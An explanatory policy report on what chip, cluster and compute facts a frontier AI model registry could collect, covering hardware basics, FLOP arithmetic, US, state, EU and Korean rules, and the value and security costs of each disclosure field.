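# Hardware disclosure for frontier AI: which chip and compute facts a model registry could collect, and what collecting them costs

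## The hardware behind a frontier model, and what a registry is for

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train and run these models on very large numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. A model registry is a government database in which developers must register their most capable models. Hardware disclosure is the part of an entry that covers which chips a developer used, how many, their combined speed, where they are and who owns them. Whoever drafts the disclosure requirements has to decide which of these facts the government needs and consider who else would want them.

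### AI chips

A frontier model is a neural network, which in practice is a very long calculation containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. These numbers are the model's weights, or parameters, and training means finding good values for them. Almost all of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, in which the computer multiplies large grids of numbers together and adds up the results. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online AI hardware textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications". An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for this arithmetic.

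The best-known kind of AI chip is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, and researchers began training neural networks on them around 2010 to 2012 (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). In 2024, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, and its H100 has become a common standard for comparing other chips.

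Some large companies design their own chips instead. Google's is the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which *How to Think About TPUs*, part of *How to Scale Your Model*, describes as basically a matrix-multiplication core attached to a stack of fast memory. TPUs run a narrower range of programs than GPUs, but early versions did far more arithmetic per dollar than the GPUs of their time, according to *How to Scale Your Model*. GPU designers have since added matrix cores, so the two designs are now more alike.

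The difference matters for a registry mostly because developers use different chips. Google uses TPUs and Amazon deploys Trainium chips, while Meta, xAI and Microsoft rely mainly on Nvidia GPUs, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres. A registry that collected only the "number of GPUs" would record almost nothing about Google's hardware.

### From chip to data centre

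Every AI chip has its own fast memory to hold the numbers it calculates with, but large models need more memory than one chip has. Google's TPU v5p has 96 gigabytes. A model with 200 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes, so it needs at least five of these chips. Chips that share a model must constantly pass intermediate results to one another, and the connections between them start to limit how fast the whole machine runs. How To Scale Your Model reports that the TPU v5p exchanges data with its own memory at about 2.5 terabytes per second, that its direct links to neighbouring chips are about 25 times slower, and that the ordinary data-centre network is slower still.

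A cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one job. Google connects up to 8,960 TPU v5p chips in one group, with each chip linked directly to its six nearest neighbours. Nvidia's groups are smaller, with up to 256 H100s, but every chip can reach every other in one hop. Slower networks then join these groups.

The size of a cluster depends partly on how the word is defined. Sastry and colleagues count any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart, though they add that developers usually keep the parts in one place because communication over distance is inefficient. A tightly wired group of Google's 2026 TPU 8t has 9,600 chips, but Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, says Google's network and software can join these groups into "a single logical cluster" of up to a million chips. Two engineers could therefore honestly report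 cluster sizes that differ by a factor of about 100.

A data centre is the building or campus that supplies the clusters with power, cooling and security. Epoch AI treats buildings near each other, usually within about 10 kilometres, as one AI data centre if they share a hardware owner or an operator, even if no network connects them. So one data centre may contain several clusters and serve several customers.

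The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of is Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI owns in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI put its capacity in November 2026 at about 1.475 million H100-equivalents, with 1,246 megawatts of power for the computing equipment. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, so the number of physical chips on the site may be quite different. The leading data centres of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

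Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI also warns there that a whole data centre need not serve a single training run. The size of a site is therefore better read as an upper limit on what any one model trained there could have used.

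### FLOP and FLOP/s

Rules and proposals about AI hardware use two units that people often confuse. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. They are related in the same way as distance and speed. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to produce it, measured in FLOP, while a cluster's compute capacity is the most operations it can perform per second, measured in FLOP/s.

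A worked case makes the difference plain. One TPU v5p can perform about 4.59 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so a full group of them has a capacity of

8,960 × 4.59 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

Suppose a developer wants to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the total above which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to notify the government. Dividing the distance by the speed gives

10²⁶ ÷ (4.1 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 2.4 × 10⁷ seconds,

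or about 280 days. Ten such groups would get there in 28 days. Both developers would report the same training compute, and one of them would own ten times the machinery. (Both would really take longer, because no job keeps every chip at its theoretical top speed.) A top speed also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. The same TPU v5p runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

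The usual abbreviations add to the confusion between an amount of computation and a speed. Dictionaries disagree on whether a "flop" is an operation or a rate, and writers use "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" for either. In its announcement of the TPU 8t, Google credits one group of chips with "121 ExaFlops of compute", which is a speed, although the wording suggests an amount. One contributor to the online discussion *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs* proposed writing FLOP for an amount and FLOP/s for a speed. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so a developer who enters a speed on a registry form where the regulator expected a month's total will be wrong by a factor of millions.

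### Training, reinforcement learning and inference

Building a model starts with pre-training, the stage that uses the most computing power. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or TPUs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

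Post-training then adapts the model to its intended use. Part of it continues the same kind of training on a smaller, selected set of examples. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the developer's software rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. The software may judge answers by people's preferences or, for mathematics and computer code, by automatically checking whether they are correct.

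The hardware needs of these later stages are changing. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) says that these stages typically take far less compute than the initial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still rates post-training as only moderately compute-intensive, but finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. A registry entry covering only pre-training would therefore miss a growing part of the work.

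Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. A single copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, but serving a popular model to many people at once takes thousands. In total, inference probably takes more hardware than training. Sastry and colleagues cite Google's estimate that inference made up 60% of its machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021, and an Amazon estimate of 90% for its cloud business. Those figures predate ChatGPT, so the split could well be different now. Newer "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, need more compute for both training and inference.

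The same chips can run inference, training and reinforcement learning because all three use the same arithmetic. In inference, the chip multiplies the input through the model's weights. Training does the same, then works backwards through the model to adjust the weights. Reinforcement learning alternates between producing answers and adjusting the weights. Manufacturers have started to make more specialised chips. Google's 2026 generation has one for training (the TPU 8t, with more raw speed) and one for inference (the TPU 8i, with faster access to memory). But Vahdat writes that "both chips can run various workloads", so the type of chip is fairly weak evidence of what a developer does with it.

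### Model registries

Registration is an old legal tool. Companies, securities dealers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens register so that others can know whom they are dealing with. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed a similar system for AI. Developers of models above a set size and capability would have to tell the government, in confidence, about each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities, but would not hand over the model itself. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal. Unlike licensing, registration requires the developer to supply information but not to pass a test or wait for permission.

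McKernon and colleagues describe many examples of such systems in other industries. In the United States, drug manufacturers register their establishments with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and list the products they make there. Separate FDA systems collect reports of harm that a drug or device may have caused to patients. In the European Union, a company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a chemical a year must register it under the REACH regulation and supply its identity, uses and safety data. The European Chemicals Agency and national authorities evaluate these submissions. American laboratories that hold certain pathogens or toxins must name the people with access and describe their security, and inspectors confirm what they report.

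None of these registries shows everything to everyone.

| Registry | What the public can see | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|
| FDA drug approvals | Basic drug information and approval status | Proprietary details such as clinical trial data |
| REACH (chemicals) | Classification and labelling | Full composition and manufacturing process |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (nuclear material) | Very little | Most quantities and locations |

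A drug manufacturer's registration covers both the product and the factory, and the hardware fields of a model registry resemble the factory part. But hardware is tied to a particular model much more loosely than a production line is tied to a particular drug, because a cluster may train one model this month, run another the next, and do work for outside customers in between.

Arguments about disclosure often confuse telling a government with telling the public, which are separate decisions. Unless the registry is hacked, a fact held there in confidence reaches only a limited number of officials with a legal duty to protect it, whereas a published fact reaches competitors, journalists, researchers and foreign intelligence services on the same day. Hadfield and colleagues contrast their confidential scheme with the EU's draft AI Act of the time, which would have put details of such models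 in a public database. McKernon and colleagues also prefer confidentiality, but would let anyone look up whether a given model is in the registry, since customers could not otherwise obey a ban on unregistered ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies sometimes need secrecy to protect trade secrets, but notes that it makes models harder for independent researchers to study.

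### Why hardware is the awkward part

Regulators like hardware because it is physical, costly and easy to count. Data, algorithms and finished models can be copied at almost no cost, whereas a chip sits in one place and does one user's work at a time. A large data centre costs up to several billion dollars, needs permits and a great deal of power, and is hard to hide. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. As Sastry and colleagues put it, "chips can be counted", unlike talent or ideas. But the facts that help regulators could also help a rival infer a company's plans and methods from the number and type of its chips. Saboteurs and spies could use the machines' locations, and a thief trying to copy a model's weights over a network could use details of the equipment protecting them. Largely for such reasons, McKernon and colleagues, who wanted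 a registry, advised against asking for detailed hardware information.

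## What existing and proposed rules ask for

Most laws on frontier AI cover developers based on how much training compute they use, but require almost no information about hardware. The main exception in force is the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to record training compute, training time and energy use. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required owners of very large clusters to report where the machines were and how fast they could run. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it.

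A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a legal duty applies to a developer. A threshold does not by itself give a government any information, and Sastry and colleagues treat collecting information as a separate policy. Their options include requiring developers and cloud companies to report training compute, and creating an international registry of AI chips.

### The 2023 executive order

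President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, created two reporting duties under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large enough computing cluster, including a cloud company that had never trained a model, had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

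The order provisionally defined a reportable cluster as machines in a single data centre, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 24 full groups of Google's TPU v5p chips, or roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's figure for the leading data centres of mid-2024 almost exactly equals this threshold. Colossus 2 would now have about 15 times that capacity if all its chips counted as one cluster.

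The cluster threshold was high compared with the model threshold. A cluster exactly at the line, running at its theoretical top speed, would perform 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or less than 12 days. A cluster a quarter of that size would need about 46 days, which is an ordinary length for a training run. Its owner could have trained a reportable model on an unreportable machine, and the government would have heard about the model only.

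The duties were in effect for a time. In January 2024, the White House announced that the Commerce Department was using the Defense Production Act to obtain reports on the most powerful models and on computing clusters able to train them.

In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule. It kept both thresholds, 10²⁶ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. It raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so a cluster spread over neighbouring buildings could count. It also would have companies calculate capacity "without sparsity". Sparsity is a chip feature that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and can double the advertised speed.

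Companies would have notified the Bureau every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including any planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. The topics it listed were mostly about models: training activities, the ownership and protection of weights, and safety tests. It expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

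President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never finalized the proposed rule. The order is still the best American precedent for drafting a hardware field, because it listed specific facts to report and defined the machine they described. Its requirements were fairly modest and did not include the type or number of chips, or which model had run on which cluster.

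### Bills in Congress

None of the AI bills now in Congress is law. Any that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced, so the bills matter mostly as drafts for the next Congress.

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, contains something close to a registry, though of developers rather than individual models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Such a company could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

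The statement has no hardware fields. It covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The addresses are those of its principal place of business and its American offices, so a developer could complete the form correctly without mentioning any data centres. Commerce would publish a list of the developers that had filed, and a missing or false statement would cost the developer $10,000 a day.

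Developers would also have to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. The report would cover the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, as well as assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It would not have to cover chips, training compute or energy.

If Commerce tried to add hardware fields later by regulation, a company that objected would have a decent legal argument. The bill lets the Under Secretary prescribe the "form and manner" of the disclosure statement, which would normally mean its layout and how to submit it. For reports of safety incidents, the bill adds an express power to require "any additional information", but the registration section has no such words. A drafter who wants to leave room for new hardware fields could copy that wording into the registration section.

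Some hardware facts might still reach outsiders through audits. Large frontier developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to all the records reasonably necessary for the audit. But the auditor would be checking whether the company follows its own safety framework, so it would look at cluster records only where they bear on that, for example when reviewing how the company protects its model weights.

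The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, and a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) likewise describes only a power to increase it. This is odd because the bill tells the Under Secretary to take account of advances in algorithms. If better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, dangerous models could fall below 10²⁶, and only Congress could lower the threshold to cover them. The July text also needs a small correction because it refers to the threshold as "subsection (l)" of a section whose definitions are numbered, not lettered.

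LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists the original bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting, and add disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The self-improvement disclosures could eventually include how much compute a company gives to automated research. None of the reported changes is a hardware field, so the revision does not seem to change what the bill asks for on hardware.

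According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), two newer bills are stricter. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December 2026, would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. In an earlier announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the draft's sponsors promise safety frameworks, incident reporting and greater transparency, but do not mention chips or compute.

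The SAFE AI Act could nonetheless lead to hardware reporting indirectly. Hashim and colleagues quote a clause that would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, hold companies to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input to limit, and CAISI could hardly enforce a limit without knowing how much compute a company was using. It would need either reports from the company or figures from its own on-site evaluators. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

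A licence application under MONITOR would be a natural place to ask about hardware. Hashim and colleagues mention no hardware question in either bill, but their comparison is only a few paragraphs long, so the omission is weak evidence that the bills don't include one.

A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal names hardware monitoring. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in its entry *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme. On request, they would supply their code, training data, weights and "detailed information regarding the training", a phrase broad enough to cover the hardware used. Violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day.

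The same bill would give the Secretary of Energy 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan would have to propose "automated and continuous monitoring of AI hardware usage", as well as of computing inputs and cloud deployments. Such monitoring would go well beyond a registry entry, which describes the hardware only as of the filing date. But the bill would require only the proposals, and Congress would have to pass another law before any such monitoring began.

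Other proposals set their thresholds partly in money. The AI Kill Switch Act, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes it, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. It would cover a system if training takes more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A threshold in dollars is easy to understand, but the amount of computing it represents changes with prices. If cloud prices halve, the $100 million threshold corresponds to twice as many operations.

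Anthropic has circulated a draft AI safety bill in Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that the company's underlying framework would cover developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Training scale again helps decide who is covered. The duties the law firm lists are testing, safety plans, public reports on new models, whistleblower protection, incident reports and outside evaluation. It lists no duty to report hardware.

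Data centres might instead have to report under environmental law. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026 would cover AI facilities, or connected groups of them, above 50 megawatts. Their operators would have to report every year to the Environmental Protection Agency on the "full range of environmental impacts", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The agency would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information.

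Fifty megawatts is not much by current standards. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, it would run about 59,000 H100-equivalents, so the bill would cover many sites too small to fall under the 2023 order. The bill would show who operates large facilities and probably how much electricity they use, but it would not link a facility to any model.

### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, including publishing a safety framework. The law does not require developers to disclose which chips they used, where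 the chips were, or how many operations the training took.

A developer therefore decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. If its engineers calculate 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the law does not apply to it, and it does not have to send California the calculation. This may matter little for companies whose models are far above the threshold, but for those near it, the state relies on the developer's own unreported calculation.

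New York's RAISE Act originally combined a compute threshold with the cost of the computing. Amendments in early 2026 brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. They also require large developers to register by filing ownership statements with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. As in the FRONTIER Act, the statement covers the company, not its machines. The law takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary of frontier AI rules for businesses.

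Illinois passed its own frontier AI bill, SB 315, in 2026, shortly before the first federal draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill is distinctive in requiring an annual independent audit of compliance, which Tam says starts in 2028. Auditors may well see hardware records, but the audit requirement does not oblige companies to file those records with the state.

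### The European Union

The EU's AI Act uses compute as a threshold and also requires developers to document it. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the usual American threshold, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its effects could spread across the EU's market and society. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, number of users and training compute. If the Commission has no figure in FLOP, it may judge training compute from cost, time or energy.

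A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. The notification must include the information needed to show that the threshold has been or will be met. Unlike in California, the regulator therefore receives the compute figure, or at least enough information to support it. The Commission has issued guidance on which computation counts. It must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, while respecting trade secrets.

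Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computational resources used for training, such as the number of floating-point operations, along with training time and known or estimated energy consumption. The requirement also covers models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, but developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. Developers provide this documentation to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. Businesses that build products on the model receive separate information that does not include training compute.

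More detailed questions appear in the Model Documentation Form, part of a voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The form asks for:

- the amount of computation used for training, and how the developer measured it
- the duration of training in calendar days and in "hardware days", broken down by type of chip
- the energy used for training, in megawatt-hours
- the computation needed for a sample inference task, with a description of the task and the hardware

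The hardware days reveal more than they appear to. Suppose a developer enters 90 calendar days, 400,000 days on Nvidia A100s and 200,000 days on H100s. Dividing the total by the calendar days gives

(400,000 + 200,000) ÷ 90 ≈ 6,700 chips

in use on average. The AI Office could therefore work out both the types of chip and their approximate number, although the form has no field for "number of chips". It would still not know where they were or who owned them.

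A developer that rents its chips may not know how much energy they used, and the form lets it omit the energy figure if the hardware or cloud provider has not supplied the necessary information. A registry can reliably collect some hardware facts only if the law also requires the provider to supply them.

Signing the Code is one way for companies to show compliance, and those that have not signed must meet the same legal duties by other means. Meta declined to sign in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which does not contain the form. Different companies' documentation may therefore not be easy to compare.

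The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Separate EU rules on energy efficiency require data about buildings. Since 2024, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment have had to report their location, size, and energy and water use to a European database. The public can see only combined figures. The rules apply to a bank's data centre as well as an AI developer's, and operators do not have to report what the machines are working on.

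### Thresholds are common and hardware reports are rare

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies safety duties to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold set by presidential decree. As is more usual for such rules, developers of these systems have to report on how they manage risks but not on their chips.

One reason for this pattern is that a threshold needs only one number, which the developer can calculate, whereas a hardware report needs definitions, an official to read it and secure storage. Another is that legislators borrow from one another. The FRONTIER Act's transparency report repeats most of California's list, and the Institute for Law & AI found the June draft that preceded it similar to the laws of California and New York. Hardware fields may therefore be missing more because later drafters copied one early choice than because each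 of them judged the facts useless.

In the table, "none reported" means that published accounts of a bill mention no hardware item.

| Rule | Who or what is covered | Hardware facts requested | Who receives them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Training above 10²⁶ operations; clusters of 10²⁰ operations per second | Existence, location and total computing power of clusters | Federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
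| Commerce proposed rule (2024) | Same two numbers, with a faster network | Quarterly notice of training runs and clusters, then answers to questions | Commerce Department | Never final |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; registration also depends on revenue and spending | None in the registration statement or public report | Not applicable | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Frontier developers | None reported | Not applicable | Proposed |
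| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | None reported, but possible limits on development inputs | Not applicable | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | None reported | Not applicable | Introduced December 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Systems above 10²⁶ operations | Training details on request; a plan for hardware monitoring | Energy Department | Proposed September 2025 |
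| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of training compute, plus a revenue test | None reported | Not applicable | In committee |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act | AI data centres above 50 megawatts | Environmental impacts of each facility | Environmental Protection Agency and, mostly, the public | In committee |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | None | Not applicable | In force |
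| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Models above 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | None | Not applicable | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | None reported | Not applicable | Audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models; extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Training compute, training time and energy | AI Office and national authorities, mostly on request | In force; Commission can fine since August 2026 |
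| EU Model Documentation Form | Companies that sign the transparency chapter of the Code | Also hardware days by chip type, and compute for a sample inference task | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Voluntary, in use |
| EU data-centre reporting | Data centres of at least 500 kilowatts | Location, size, energy and water use | European database; the public sees combined figures | In force |
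| South Korea AI Basic Act | Systems above 10²⁶ operations | None | Not applicable | In force |

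## Which hardware facts answer which questions

A hardware fact is worth collecting if it could change what an official does. The most useful are a model's training compute, the developer's total capacity and the name of the company that runs the machines. Chip types and counts mostly help officials check the other figures. Training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do, and some leading models of 2026 fell below the usual legal threshold. But governments can still use training compute to choose whom to examine.

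### The 2024 proposal

McKernon and colleagues firmly recommended only two hardware fields. One is the total compute capacity, in FLOP/s, of the clusters that train and run the developer's models. The other is whether the model runs on the developer's own premises or in the cloud, with the name of any cloud provider. They recommended less strongly that developers report:

- the total number of AI chips they use for training and inference
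- the makers and models of those chips
- any hardware changes that could significantly increase total capacity

Training compute is a required entry too, but they list it separately from hardware.

McKernon and colleagues advise against asking for more detailed hardware information, such as the locations of data centres or full equipment lists, because saboteurs, spies and thieves could use it. Leaked records might also spread advanced techniques or intensify the race between companies. Developers who see their hardware as a competitive secret might resist the whole registry. McKernon and colleagues note that the US government already keeps sensitive records on nuclear plants and chemical factories, but that a 2015 breach of its personnel office affected 22.1 million records.

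McKernon and colleagues' remaining reason was that officials would gain no "clear, immediate advantage" from the details. This was debatable even in September 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed to collect cluster reports every quarter. They accept that the size and location of clusters could help governments design and enforce hardware rules in the near future, so their argument depends largely on the benefit not being immediate. More than two years have passed since September 2024, and a draft bill in Congress would now let an agency limit what companies put into AI development.

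The recommendations also don't fit the reasons given for them very well. One stated danger is that outsiders could learn the type and amount of a developer's hardware, yet the weaker recommendations include disclosing both. The main thing they leave out is the hardware's location.

### A proposal that asks for more

A few months earlier, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a more demanding scheme. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes a warning system, based on interviews with 66 experts, for dangerous abilities such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Developers and outside testers would report such abilities to a government coordinator, who would alert the agencies able to respond. Each report would include the amount of compute, the training time, the number and variety of chips, how they were networked,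 where they were and who provided them.

A developer would hand over these details only after someone had found a worrying ability in a model, whereas a registry collects the same facts about every model above a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues also expect that the coordinator would not pass on some of the information in a report.

The two proposals, written within months of each other, take nearly opposite views of which secrets matter most. O'Brien and colleagues would leave out a model's architecture, training data and training techniques, because a rival or thief could use them to build a competing system. McKernon and colleagues ask for a general description of the architecture and the amount and type of training data, but not for detailed hardware information. Neither group probably had much evidence about which disclosures harm a company, so it makes sense to judge each field by what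 an official could do with it.

### Training compute

A regulator can use training compute to decide whether a model belongs in the registry. McKernon and colleagues would also use it to decide when a new version of a registered model needs a full new entry, for example when its compute exceeds the previous highest in its model family by 20%. For smaller changes, the developer would usually report only the new version's name.

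The figure is also useful after testers discover a dangerous ability. Suppose they find that a model can break into the software that runs a power grid. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the government could then order tests of other models trained on a similar scale, to see whether the ability is more widespread. An agency that already had training compute figures for every model would know which ones to test first.

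An agency cannot use the field to find a developer who never registers. The agency would also get the information fairly late, because McKernon and colleagues would require registration only before public release, after the main training is over. An agency that wants to intervene during training needs earlier notice.

A more serious problem is where to put the threshold. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026). These include some models that advanced the frontier, and some used considerably less compute than that. A registry that tested only whether a model exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP would miss all of them.

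Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects the threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the recommendation more credible than if it came from a company that the threshold would not disadvantage.

McKernon and colleagues partly guarded against the problem by making compute one of several tests, any of which would qualify a model. In their example, a model would also qualify if it was trained on at least 10¹⁴ tokens (words or parts of words) or had at least 10¹² active parameters. The compute threshold would fall to 10²³ FLOP for models specialised in areas such as biological design or cyberattacks, where a small model could still be dangerous.

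### Capacity and planned growth

Compute capacity is more useful for judging what a company could do next. McKernon and colleagues call it a proxy for a model's capability, which isn't quite right, because a slower cluster can produce the same model if it runs for longer. At top speed, 100,000 H100s need almost 12 days for 10²⁶ operations, whereas Colossus 2, with all its chips on one job, would need

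10²⁶ ÷ (1.475 × 10²¹) ≈ 68,000 seconds,

or about 19 hours. But the owner of the larger site could train a much bigger model next, run many more experiments or serve many more customers.

This makes capacity a good field for forecasting, which McKernon and colleagues list among the purposes of a registry. An agency could use capacity data to decide how many evaluators to hire, when to expect the next generation of models and when to revise a threshold. Outsiders can already estimate some of this capacity. Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), put the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, but described its estimates for individual frontier developers as more tentative than its usual data.

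The uncertainty is understandable, because a satellite can photograph a data centre's cooling equipment but can't show which tenant is using the chips. Only a developer and its compute providers know how much capacity the developer has. This is probably the best answer to the claim that officials would gain little from hardware reports, and it supports collecting the one number that McKernon and colleagues firmly recommended.

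Data on planned growth extends the forecast and is the natural information to collect for any policy on the pace of development. Sastry and colleagues list changing the overall pace of AI progress as one thing governments could try to do through compute. A government that wants to limit growth has to hear about new capacity before the company installs it, since ordering a company to switch off chips it has already paid for is much harder. The 2024 recommendation refers to "significant changes to hardware infrastructure", which may or may not include plans. A drafter could fix this by asking for the capacity a developer expects to have in six or twelve months.

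Plans are less reliable than inventories because power connections come late, suppliers miss deliveries, and companies cancel orders. A regulator can use the field to decide when to ask more questions, but shouldn't penalise a developer merely because a forecast turned out wrong.

### Chip types and numbers

Officials need the chip type to interpret a chip count, because a thousand old chips may do less work than a hundred new ones. With both facts, they can check the capacity a developer reports. For example, a developer that reports 50,000 H100s and a capacity of 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s has made a mistake, since 50,000 H100s can reach only about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

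McKernon and colleagues suggest that a registry could also help identify violations of US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to some rival countries. A company is unlikely to report chips it smuggled in, so comparing the registry with the manufacturer's sales records seems more promising. If a company bought 200,000 controlled chips and reports 120,000, an export officer could ask where the other 80,000 are.

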